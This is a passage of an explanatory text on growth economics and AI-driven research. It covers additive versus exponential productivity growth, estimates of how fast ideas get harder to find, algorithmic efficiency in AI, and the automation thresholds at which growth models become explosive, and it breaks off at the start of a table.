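Even the steady modern growth rate is in dispute. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. (Jones here is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones.) If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. The growth rate was therefore 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years.

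They fitted both patterns to the years 1947 to 1983 and projected them to 2019. The additive pattern, with its equal steps, stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential curve ran far above it. In a longer test on US data from 1890 to 2022, they began with 90% confidence in exponential growth and ended almost certain of the additive pattern. The additive pattern also gave better forecasts in most of the 23 countries they examined.

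On this view, productivity growth seems to have slowed only because it is compared with a constant percentage rate. Growth of 2.5% a year, compounded from 1947, would have made productivity 5.9 times as high by 2019. Adding 2.5% of the 1947 level each year makes it 2.8 times as high, and the difference does not reflect a failure of innovation. Income per person can still grow at a fairly steady rate, because firms add capital as productivity rises, which makes the yearly gains in output per hour get larger even when the gains in productivity do not.

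In the United States, the steps became roughly three times as large between the 1930s and 1950, and Philippon finds an earlier increase around 1830. Growth can therefore have constant steps within an era and still accelerate across eras, though two increases are weak evidence of a trend, as are Hanson's two speed-ups. The test also could not distinguish the patterns before about 1960, because the jump in the 1930s looks much like exponential growth.

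Jones and colleagues interpret their result as a β of about 1, the value at which constant research effort adds a constant amount to technology each year. But research effort has grown, so β must be higher. If research effort grows 3% a year while technology grows 1.5%, and λ is 1, the yearly additions stay equal only if β is 3. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their finding does not explain why growth has not sped up despite so many more researchers.

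Whether an AI forecast implies acceleration depends on the benchmark. If US productivity keeps rising by the same amount each year, its growth rate will fall from about 0.84% in 2026 to 0.72% in 2046. An AI boom that held the rate at 0.84% would not count as acceleration against an exponential benchmark, but it would against a linear one, because the yearly increases would have to be about 18% larger by 2046 than they are now.

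## Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find

The records of past centuries are too rough to estimate β precisely, so economists use modern data on research. They choose a measure of technology and a measure of the research effort behind it, then divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. Under certain conditions, this ratio equals the return to research *r*, which must be above 1 for fully automated research on AI software to accelerate.

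### Why the ratio works, and when it fails

It follows from the growth equation that

growth rate of *g* = λ*g*_R − β*g*,

where *g*_R is the growth rate of research effort. On a balanced path this is zero, so *g*/*g*_R = λ/β = *r*.

Off that path, the ratio is too high when technology growth is slowing and too low when it is speeding up. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true *r* is 1. In a young field, technology might improve 50% a year while research effort grows 10%. The ratio is then 5, and the growth rate is falling by 40% a year as the easy ideas run out. If a funding boom has just raised the growth of research effort to 50% while technology still improves 10% a year, the ratio is 0.2. The simple ratio is therefore unreliable if technology grew much faster in one half of the period than in the other, which an analyst can check.

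Even on a balanced path, economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, *r*, from the data. They therefore often assume that λ is 1 and report β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy. That gives an *r* of about 0.31, as does λ = 1 with β = 3.2. Both pairs give the same long-run forecasts, but a tenfold rise in research effort at first makes growth ten times as fast with λ = 1 and only 5.6 times as fast with λ = 3/4.

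### The American economy, chips, crops and medicine

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β% each time technology improves by 1%, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. This method allows the growth rate to change, so it does not require a balanced path, but it requires an assumption about λ.

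For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity. They measure research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property, such as software and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. In the 2017 working-paper version, they report that this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

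Their central estimate of β is 3.1, with technology growth of about 1.65% a year (5.1/1.65 ≈ 3.1). The simple ratio of growth rates gives a lower β, 4.3/1.65 = 2.6, because it ignores the slowdown in productivity growth over the period. That would put the return to research at 0.38 instead of 0.32.

For computer chips, the measure of technology is the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, or grown 35% a year. Doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen 6.8% a year, so β is 6.8/35 ≈ 0.2 and *r* is about 5.

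Research productivity has thus fallen faster per year for chips than for research in general, but much less for each doubling of the technology. It falls by 13% when chip density doubles and by 88% when the technology of the whole economy doubles, so comparing only the yearly declines would rank the two in the wrong order.

The figure for chips also depends on how technology is measured. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, technology would have grown half as fast, β would be 0.4 and *r* would be 2.5. An estimate of *r* is relevant to a feedback loop only if it measures technology in the units that matter for that loop.

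Bloom and colleagues also studied individual crops and diseases, because research productivity could be steady within each product even if it fell across the economy. It fell about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, by about 10% a year on average.

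The evidence for the economy-wide estimate is weaker than its precision suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the American data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. The best fit has a β of 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5. The analysis could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers have no effect on productivity. If λ is positive, *r* is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The value of 3.1 is therefore reasonable for someone who already believes that research drives productivity, but the data do not establish that it does.

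### What a chess program shows about the simple ratio

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating *r*. The simplest divides the growth rates. Linear regression fits a straight-line approximation of the growth equation to data recorded at frequent intervals. Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian estimation starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the available data, so it can be used even when there are very few data points.

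Stockfish, an open-source chess program, provides unusually good data. Its developers record its playing strength after each improvement, and Erdil and colleagues used these records to calculate how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests of new versions that volunteers' computers completed each day. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Maximum likelihood estimation gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an *r* of only 0.83.

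With those exponents, 23% growth in testing can sustain only 19% growth in efficiency. A 55% growth rate would fall by about 17% a year, so Stockfish was far from a balanced growth path. The choice of method moves the estimate from well above the critical value of 1 to slightly below it.

| Field | Simple ratio | Statistical estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
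| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability. Each of those estimates uses a single figure for efficiency growth and measures research effort by the number of people who published on the subject. That is too little data to check whether the growth equation fits the field, so the chess estimate deserves more weight as a test of method. But developing a chess program takes far less computing power than developing a large language model.

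### From raw growth rates to an estimate for AI

For AI models, the usual measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to measure its growth. The first is to pick a level of ability and track how quickly the computing power needed to reach it falls. This estimate can be badly wrong when it is based on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computing power, a rate of improvement that would amount to a 244-million-fold gain over a year. The second is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to computing power and release date, but the result depends on the assumed form of that relationship.

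Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, with some higher. The most widely used estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the computing power needed for a given performance in pretraining halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Another estimate, which tries to cover the whole training process, is 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. That guess includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or a system that reasons step by step.

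Research effort has also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

An estimate of *r* takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

- Computing power needed halves every 8.4 months, or 0.7 years. The continuous growth rate of efficiency is ln 2/0.7 = 0.99 a year, or about 2.7-fold.
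- OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after November 2022, a continuous rate of 0.85.
- The return to research is 0.99/0.85 = 1.16.

The growth rates must be calculated with logarithms. A tenfold gain is a 900% increase, and a 2.3-fold gain is about a 130% increase. Dividing those percentages gives almost 7, but the correct ratio, using logarithms, is 2.7.

This calculation treats people as the only input to research, although laboratories also need computing power for experiments. To include both, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. These weights are right if laboratories spend efficiently, because an extra dollar then adds as much to research whichever input it buys. If computing power takes two thirds of the budget and grows 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of 1.3), research effort grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15.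 The return to research then falls to 0.99/1.15 = 0.86.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r*, counting staff only | *r*, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| Tenfold | 2.71 | 2.00 |

Published estimates cover much the same range. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). A newer estimate, from Cunningham and colleagues, uses 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

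Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides efficiency growth by staff growth and gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The figure for efficiency growth is the average of four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and the figure for staff growth is 0.86. Much of this work uses the same data, particularly the threefold figure for language models, so the clustering of results around 1 is weaker evidence than the number of estimates suggests.

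The periods often don't match either. The 8.4-month halving time covers 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures begin in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly before then, matching the periods would raise *r*. Recent data are also unlikely to describe a balanced path, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

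### Errors in the measures and their direction

Leaving out experimental computing power makes *r* too high whenever computing power has grown faster than staff, which is why including it lowers the estimate from 1.16 to 0.86. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and computing power grew together, so an estimate may attribute to researchers gains that extra chips made possible. More historical data of the same kind would not separate the two. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They admit that this would be expensive and, as a cheap substitute, suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

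Mismeasuring quality can bias the estimate in either direction. If a laboratory hires less productive people as it expands, its headcount grows faster than its real research effort and *r* comes out too low, whereas *r* comes out too high if its staff are becoming more skilled. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests without making them much more useful, which inflates measured efficiency growth and therefore *r*.

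*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, has the same effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training computing power. This is a thirtyfold gain only if the computing power used to train the larger model is left out. Estimates that omit post-training have the opposite bias, since they miss a large source of recent progress.

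Training efficiency may also be the wrong quantity to measure, because a laboratory's supply of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it needs to *run* a trained model. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Dividing the natural log of 3.2 by staff growth of 0.85 gives an *r* of about 1.4, so the usual measure may be slightly too low. The 3.2-fold estimate comes from a small number of openly available models over less than two years.

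Spillovers from other sectors usually make estimates of *r* too high. If a field benefits from discoveries made elsewhere, and the analyst counts only the field's own researchers, those researchers get credit for other people's work. The bias is largest when outside research grows faster than the field's own. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not count the researchers behind the electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs responsible for the progress.

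Counting only staff at the leading firms in a new field can also make *r* too low, because those firms grow from almost nothing. Staff at the leading AI laboratories more than double each year, while research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow only about 23%. If the whole sector contributes to progress, Tadepalli's efficiency figure of 0.92 implies an *r* of about 4 instead of 1.07, and few other choices in the calculation change the result as much.

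### Progress that appears only at large scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as one number that applies to every model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption against an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. All the improvements together, including the change of basic design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

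Much of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes with two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it around 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage grew because the models got larger, without any new invention.

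The switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to the largest models of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

This makes *r* too high for judging whether AI research could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. Part of the apparently steady flow of ideas comes from a few old ones becoming more useful as laboratories buy more computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the findings imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. With staff growth of 0.85, *r* is 1.08 at large scale and 0.48 at small scale. If only the improvements that help equally at every scale count, efficiency grew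 about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year, and *r* is close to 0.1.

The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic. It leaves out post-training and better data, and Epoch AI's article attributes much of recent progress to data. The experiments used small models, and applying their results to the largest models of 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found ideas that work at large scale because they expected to keep buying chips. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for ideas that make better use of small training runs, and we cannot tell from past data how many such ideas exist.

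Epoch AI's article compares this bias with the one from outdated estimates of efficiency growth. Using tenfold growth instead of threefold would roughly double *r*, while excluding gains that depend on scale would lower it by an unknown amount. The article's author, Anson Ho, now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out. To narrow the range of estimates, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their efficiency gains at several training scales.

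## Adding automation: when machines do the research

In Kremer's model, better technology supports a larger population, which produces more ideas. This feedback ended when rising incomes stopped leading parents to have more children. Machines that do research could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more of them. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much research is automated, whether machines also make goods, and how fast ideas get harder to find in the fields that improve the machines.

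### Automating research one task at a time

The usual way to put automated research into a growth model comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The paper treats research as a large number of tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and analysing data. People can do all of these tasks, but machines can do only the automated ones. The automation share, *f*, is the fraction of tasks that machines do.

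Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks in a single step and then become very plentiful. The effect depends on how easily one task substitutes for another.

- With an elasticity of substitution below 1, people remain the scarce input, and the gain is a one-time rise in the level of technology. At an elasticity of 0.5, effective research effort ends up four times as high, because the same researchers now cover half as many tasks. If β is 3.1, technology is eventually 1.6 times as high as it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate.
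- With an elasticity of exactly 1, long-run growth is permanently higher, because an input that the economy can accumulate now has more weight in research.
- With an elasticity above 1, research can do without people altogether, and growth becomes explosive under fairly general conditions.

In the last case, ordinary investment in equipment would already have been enough without AI. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural assumption.

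Machines can also take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year makes research effort grow 2% a year. At β = 3.1, that sustains technology growth of about 0.65% a year. Growth is higher than without automation, but it doesn't accelerate. This pattern may describe the past century fairly well.

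Full automation of research removes the limit set by the number of human researchers. If producing goods still requires workers, output rises in proportion to technology, and so does the stock of machines bought with that output. A 1% improvement in technology therefore brings 1% more research effort, so growth accelerates if the return to research is above 1. The same threshold applies to AI systems that improve their own software, but here the feedback runs through investment. Aghion and colleagues warn that the evidence points to ideas getting harder to find, and automating research does not change which ideas are left to find. They allow that part of the difficulty may come from the years a person needs to learn what others already know, a problem machines might not have.

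Even partial automation can be enough if the elasticity is exactly 1. Let *f*_Y be the share of tasks that machines do in making goods and *f*_R their share in research. The loop has two halves:

1. Technology that is 1% better raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Capital ends up 1/(1 − *f*_Y)% higher.
2. Capital that is 1% higher speeds up discovery by *f*_R%. Technology then rises until the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra effort, which leaves it *f*_R/β% higher.

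Growth is explosive if one trip round the loop returns more than it started with:

*f*_R / [(1 − *f*_Y) × β] > 1.

If machines do half of the tasks in both goods production and research, the left-hand side is 2 when β = 0.5 but only 0.32 when β = 3.1. With β = 3.1, machines would have to do 76% of the tasks in both before growth exploded.

Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof of this condition, but the condition did not change. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a shorter proof that he obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

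Faster research can also reduce the reward for doing it. In another of the models by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation takes two steps, the first of which machines can do and the second of which people must do. If machines speed up the first step, new products replace old ones sooner, so a firm has less time to earn back what it pays its human researchers. Firms then hire fewer of them, and in the extreme case growth tapers off. This argument applies only while firms must pay people out of future profits to do some essential part of research.

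### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two abilities that discussions of AI often treat as one. Machines that can do all production work can copy themselves by building more machines, while machines that can do research can improve themselves by finding better designs.

Building more copies of existing machines can produce fast growth without new ideas. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $50 worth of output a year, the economy reinvests 40% of that output in more machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows 10% a year for as long as there is room for them. If technology also improves at a constant rate, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and growth becomes double-exponential.

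If a natural resource such as land is scarce, full automation no longer makes growth keep accelerating, but growth can still settle at a rate more than ten times as high as before. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. If full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95% and leaves 5% for land, technology growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

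Self-improvement without copying is weaker because the stock of research machines grows only as fast as output, and output still needs workers. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return to research of one third for the whole economy. At that value, a 1% gain in technology funds enough extra research to raise technology by only another third of a percent. Growth therefore fades if the population is constant. If the population grows by 1% a year, fully automating research raises long-run growth from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year.

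The transition could still bring a large gain in the level of technology. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, based on one estimate of the brain's computing power and assuming software as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips had been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would give 640 million virtual researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a research workforce of that size would eventually make technology about four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Those advances might include the robots that would let machines copy themselves, so automating research alone could lead to lasting acceleration even though the research loop is too weak to sustain it.

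The return to research might also be higher for machines than for people. A bigger budget can pay for one larger system instead of many separate brains that communicate slowly. Laboratories can run copies of the best system, while a growing human workforce has to draw on less able researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about three fifths for the economy-wide return, after correcting for this decline in average ability. That would make long-run growth 1.5 times population growth, but the return is still below the threshold of 1.

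If production is fully automated and no resource is scarce, growth is hyperbolic whenever machines have any role in research, whatever the value of β. If land has a 5% share and β = 3.1, machines need a weight of only about 0.16 in research for hyperbolic growth. Trammell and Korinek expect resource constraints to tighten eventually, so the acceleration would be long but not permanent.

### Today's economy in a single equation

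The most detailed attempt to quantify these loops is the model by Davidson and colleagues, published as National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155. Its simplest version has one technology for the whole economy. The condition for explosive growth is that capital's weight in research is greater than β times labour's share of income, which is the condition above rearranged.

With β = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, capital's weight in research would have to exceed 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86 to meet the condition. Its actual weight is about 0.1, so it would have to rise almost 19-fold. Even if machines did all research, the weight would rise only to 1, and each pass through the feedback loop would produce a gain 1/1.86 = 54% as large as the one before.

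On these figures, automating research in general does not make growth explode. Davidson and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they separate the technologies that make AI more productive from all the others. For each percentage rise in research effort, software and computer chips have improved much more than the rest of the economy, and better software and chips directly increase the supply of artificial researchers.

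### Software and hardware feeding each other

The supply of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of each chip and of the software. Better software lets the same chips do more research on chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers who work on software. This is the technological loop, and judging its strength requires following gains back and forth between the two fields.

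The first step is to write down how much a lasting 1% gain in each field would eventually raise technology in every field. The table below uses invented figures.

| A 1% gain in | raises software by | raises hardware by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Hardware | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Each field's effect on itself is only 0.5, so neither would accelerate alone. But suppose software improves by 3% and hardware by 2%. In the next round software gains 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.3%, and hardware gains 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2%. Both gains are 1.1 times as large as before, so every further round multiplies them by 1.1 again. This multiplier is the table's largest *eigenvalue*, and growth accelerates if it is above 1 and fades if it is below. Other starting gains, such as 5% in software and none in hardware, move towards the 3-to-2 proportion after a few rounds, so whether growth accelerates doesn't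 depend on where progress begins.

In the model of AI research the calculation is simpler. Software and hardware affect research only through the total supply of AI labour, and a 1% gain in either raises that supply by 1%. Both rows of the table are therefore the same, and the eigenvalue equals the sum of the two entries in a row. If software research returns 0.5 and hardware research 0.6, the multiplier is 1.1. This is why Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) can add up the returns to research in software, chip design and chip production and compare the total with 1. (Forethought, a research organisation, guesses that the software loop would accelerate with a probability of about 50% by itself, and that all three together would do so with a probability of about 90%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.)

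### The condition for the whole economy

The full model adds the economic loop, in which part of the extra output buys more chips. Let *f*, with a subscript for the sector, be the share of workers' present tasks in that sector that AI does. Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. This has four effects.

- **Goods and services.** Output eventually rises by *f*_Y%, and spending on chips rises with it.
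- **Software research.** Software becomes *f*_S/β_S% more efficient.
- **Hardware research.** Chips become *f*_H/β_H% more efficient.
- **All other research.** General technology improves by *f*_A/β_A%. With the capital this pays for, output and spending on chips rise by *f*_A/((1 − α)β_A)%, where α is capital's share of income.

Each of these effects adds to the supply of AI labour. Growth becomes explosive if together they add more than the 1% that started the process:

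*f*_Y + *f*_S/β_S + *f*_H/β_H + *f*_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put this in terms of money: growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

The model uses β values from the kinds of estimates described in the previous section, with λ set to 1.

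| Sector | β | What full automation adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| All other research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

The weights add up to 7.54. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 1/7.54, or about 13%. If AI automates tasks only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and if it automates them only in hardware research, the threshold is 20%. Fully automating software research alone gives a sum of 1, which is the boundary between exponential and explosive growth.

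The 13% threshold is far below the 76% that the single-technology model required. Part of the gap arises because the 76% includes work that machines already do. But most of it comes from treating AI's own technologies separately, since removing the software and hardware terms from the sum above raises the threshold to 65% of workers' present tasks. Hardware research alone supplies two thirds of the total when 13% of tasks are automated everywhere.

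The weights also show that automation counts for most in hardware research, where a task adds five times as much to the sum as an equally large task in making goods. (The column puts the ratio at about ten, but the values above give five.) Below the threshold, the effect on growth is very uneven. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, so the last few percentage points before the threshold raise growth more than all the earlier ones. Extrapolating from the mild effect of the first 5% would therefore badly underestimate the effect of the next 8%.

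### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output reaches infinity within six years.

In the sum, software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, goods 0.05 and other research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Without the 5% automation in the other sectors, the total would be 1, and the model would never reach infinity. When β_S is 1 and AI does all software research, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the amount of computing power. If software efficiency is tripling each year, it keeps tripling while the amount of computing power is fixed, but starts to grow ninefold a year if that amount doubles. A small contribution from AI to designing and making chips is therefore enough to turn steady growth into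 acceleration.

The six-year figure depends on several assumptions besides these shares. Software research has to be fully automated from the start, so the six years exclude the time needed to automate it. No task in research or production can hold up the others. Improved chips have to reach data centres without the years it takes to build a factory. Davidson and colleagues describe the calibration as a back-of-the-envelope illustration and stress that if the sum is only slightly above 1, output could take many decades to reach infinity.

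### What counts as 13% of tasks

Surveys of how many occupations use AI do not measure *f*, so they cannot show whether the economy has passed the 13% threshold. The model weights each task by its share of labour costs, so if 13% of tasks are automated but they account for only 3% of those costs, *f* is 3%. A task also counts as automated only if AI does it in place of a worker. If an AI assistant makes a programmer faster but the programmer still has to read every line, only part of the job has been automated.

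The condition also treats the shares as fixed. They will probably rise as AI improves, but they can also fall, because people keep creating new kinds of work. A forecast that holds the list of tasks fixed while the economy grows a thousandfold leaves out this new work. Trammell and Korinek point to web developers and data scientists, occupations that did not exist a few decades ago, and warn that extrapolating from today's tasks may greatly underestimate the distance to full automation.

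### Tasks that substitute too easily

Assuming an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks lowers the threshold more than any other assumption. A huge supply of AI labour in 13% of tasks can then make up for a shortage of people in the other 87%, and there is no limit to how much output can rise. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour in 13% of the tasks needed to make goods could raise output by at most 32%, because the remaining tasks would hold back production.

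The history of computing shows how strong this assumption is. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest machines of 2016 calculated about 10^11 times as fast as those of 1943. If computers had done 13% of workers' tasks throughout that period and the elasticity were 1, their speed alone would have raised output 27-fold. Growth of 2% a year raises income per person only about fourfold over those 73 years. A model with an elasticity of 1 can therefore fit the past only if computers' share of the work was very small. Their share was much less than 13% for most of that time, so the comparison does not measure the elasticity.

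Chip design is a more direct test. For decades, engineers have left much of the layout and checking of circuits to software. If those tasks made up more than a fifth of chip designers' work in the 1970s, a 20% threshold for hardware research implies that progress in chips should have accelerated on its own. Instead, it took ever more researchers to keep the pace steady. Defenders of the threshold could reply that the automated share was smaller than a fifth, or that the software was a set of narrow tools rather than a general supply of labour. Either reply makes it less clear what the 20% refers to.

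Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model to past automation, with an elasticity well below 1, and find that automating the production of both goods and ideas makes growth accelerate only very slowly. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. A forecaster can test how much a result depends on the elasticity by lowering it to 0.5 and leaving the automation shares unchanged. If the explosion disappears, as it does here, the forecast depends on how fast automation continues rather than on whether it has passed a fixed threshold.

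### If chips become harder to improve

Hardware research has a weight of 5 only because β_H is 0.2. That value of β_H is based on half a century of growth in the number of transistors per chip, and there are several reasons to think the right value is higher.

Trammell and Korinek note that a return to research of 5 is based on the assumption that the chip industry gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. It certainly gained from optics, chemistry and materials science. Forethought starts from the same return of 5 and lowers it to about 3 if thinking work makes up only 60% of the inputs to hardware research, with equipment and materials as the rest. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then reduces it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. It also notes that experts see current chipmaking methods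 approaching physical limits.

The next table recalculates the thresholds with higher values of β_H and everything else unchanged.

| β_H | Return to hardware research | All sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (used in the model) | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.25 (Forethought, after adjustments) | 4 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.33 (Forethought, thinking work only) | 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
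| 0.4 (usefulness rises with the square root of transistor count) | 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 (same as software) | 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 (same as the whole economy) | 0.32 | 35% | 76% | impossible |

The threshold for automation in all sectors is not very sensitive to how hard chips are to improve, because automating goods production contributes to the sum regardless. Doubling β_H to 0.4 raises the threshold from 13% to 20%, and even if chips were as hard to improve as technology in general, it would be 35%. The thresholds for automating research alone are much more sensitive. If chips were only as easy to improve as software, AI would have to do half of all software and hardware research, instead of a sixth.

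The six-year simulation is fragile in a different way, because it depends on the return to software research. With β_H = 1, its sum falls from 1.33 to 1.13, so the infinity would come later, but the sum stays above the threshold because fully automated software research already contributes 1. That contribution is the return to software research, and the previous section found estimates on both sides of 1. With 0.86, the value from counting both staff and computing power, the sum is 1.19 if β_H is 0.2 and 0.99 if β_H is 1. In the second case growth does not accelerate, even though AI does every task in software research.

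## Checking what could hold back an automated research workforce

In the six-year simulation, nothing limits how much AI researchers can add. Each doubling of their number speeds up research by the same percentage, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Real research also requires experiments, includes tasks that AI may do badly, and has steps that must wait for other steps. If any of these remains a bottleneck, it limits total research effort, and a feedback loop that passes the earlier tests can still stall.

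### The ceiling when inputs complement each other

Suppose AI does a share *s* of research tasks and people do the rest. The amount of work on each human task is 1, and the amount on each AI task is *x*. Let σ now stand for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (in the earlier test, it stood for the feedback from technology to research effort). Research effort is then

*R* = [*s* × *x*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

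If σ is below 1, the exponent on *x* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more plentiful. What remains is the ceiling:

*R* → (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1)).

With *s* = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, unlimited AI work only doubles research effort. Most of the gain comes early, since ten times as much AI work raises effort to 1.82 times its initial level.

This formula holds the work on each human task fixed. If people move from the tasks AI took over to the remaining ones, the ceiling rises to (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives the fourfold increase mentioned earlier. Researchers can often switch tasks in this way, but telescopes and chips cannot substitute for each other. The table gives the first ceiling, with the second in brackets.

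| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
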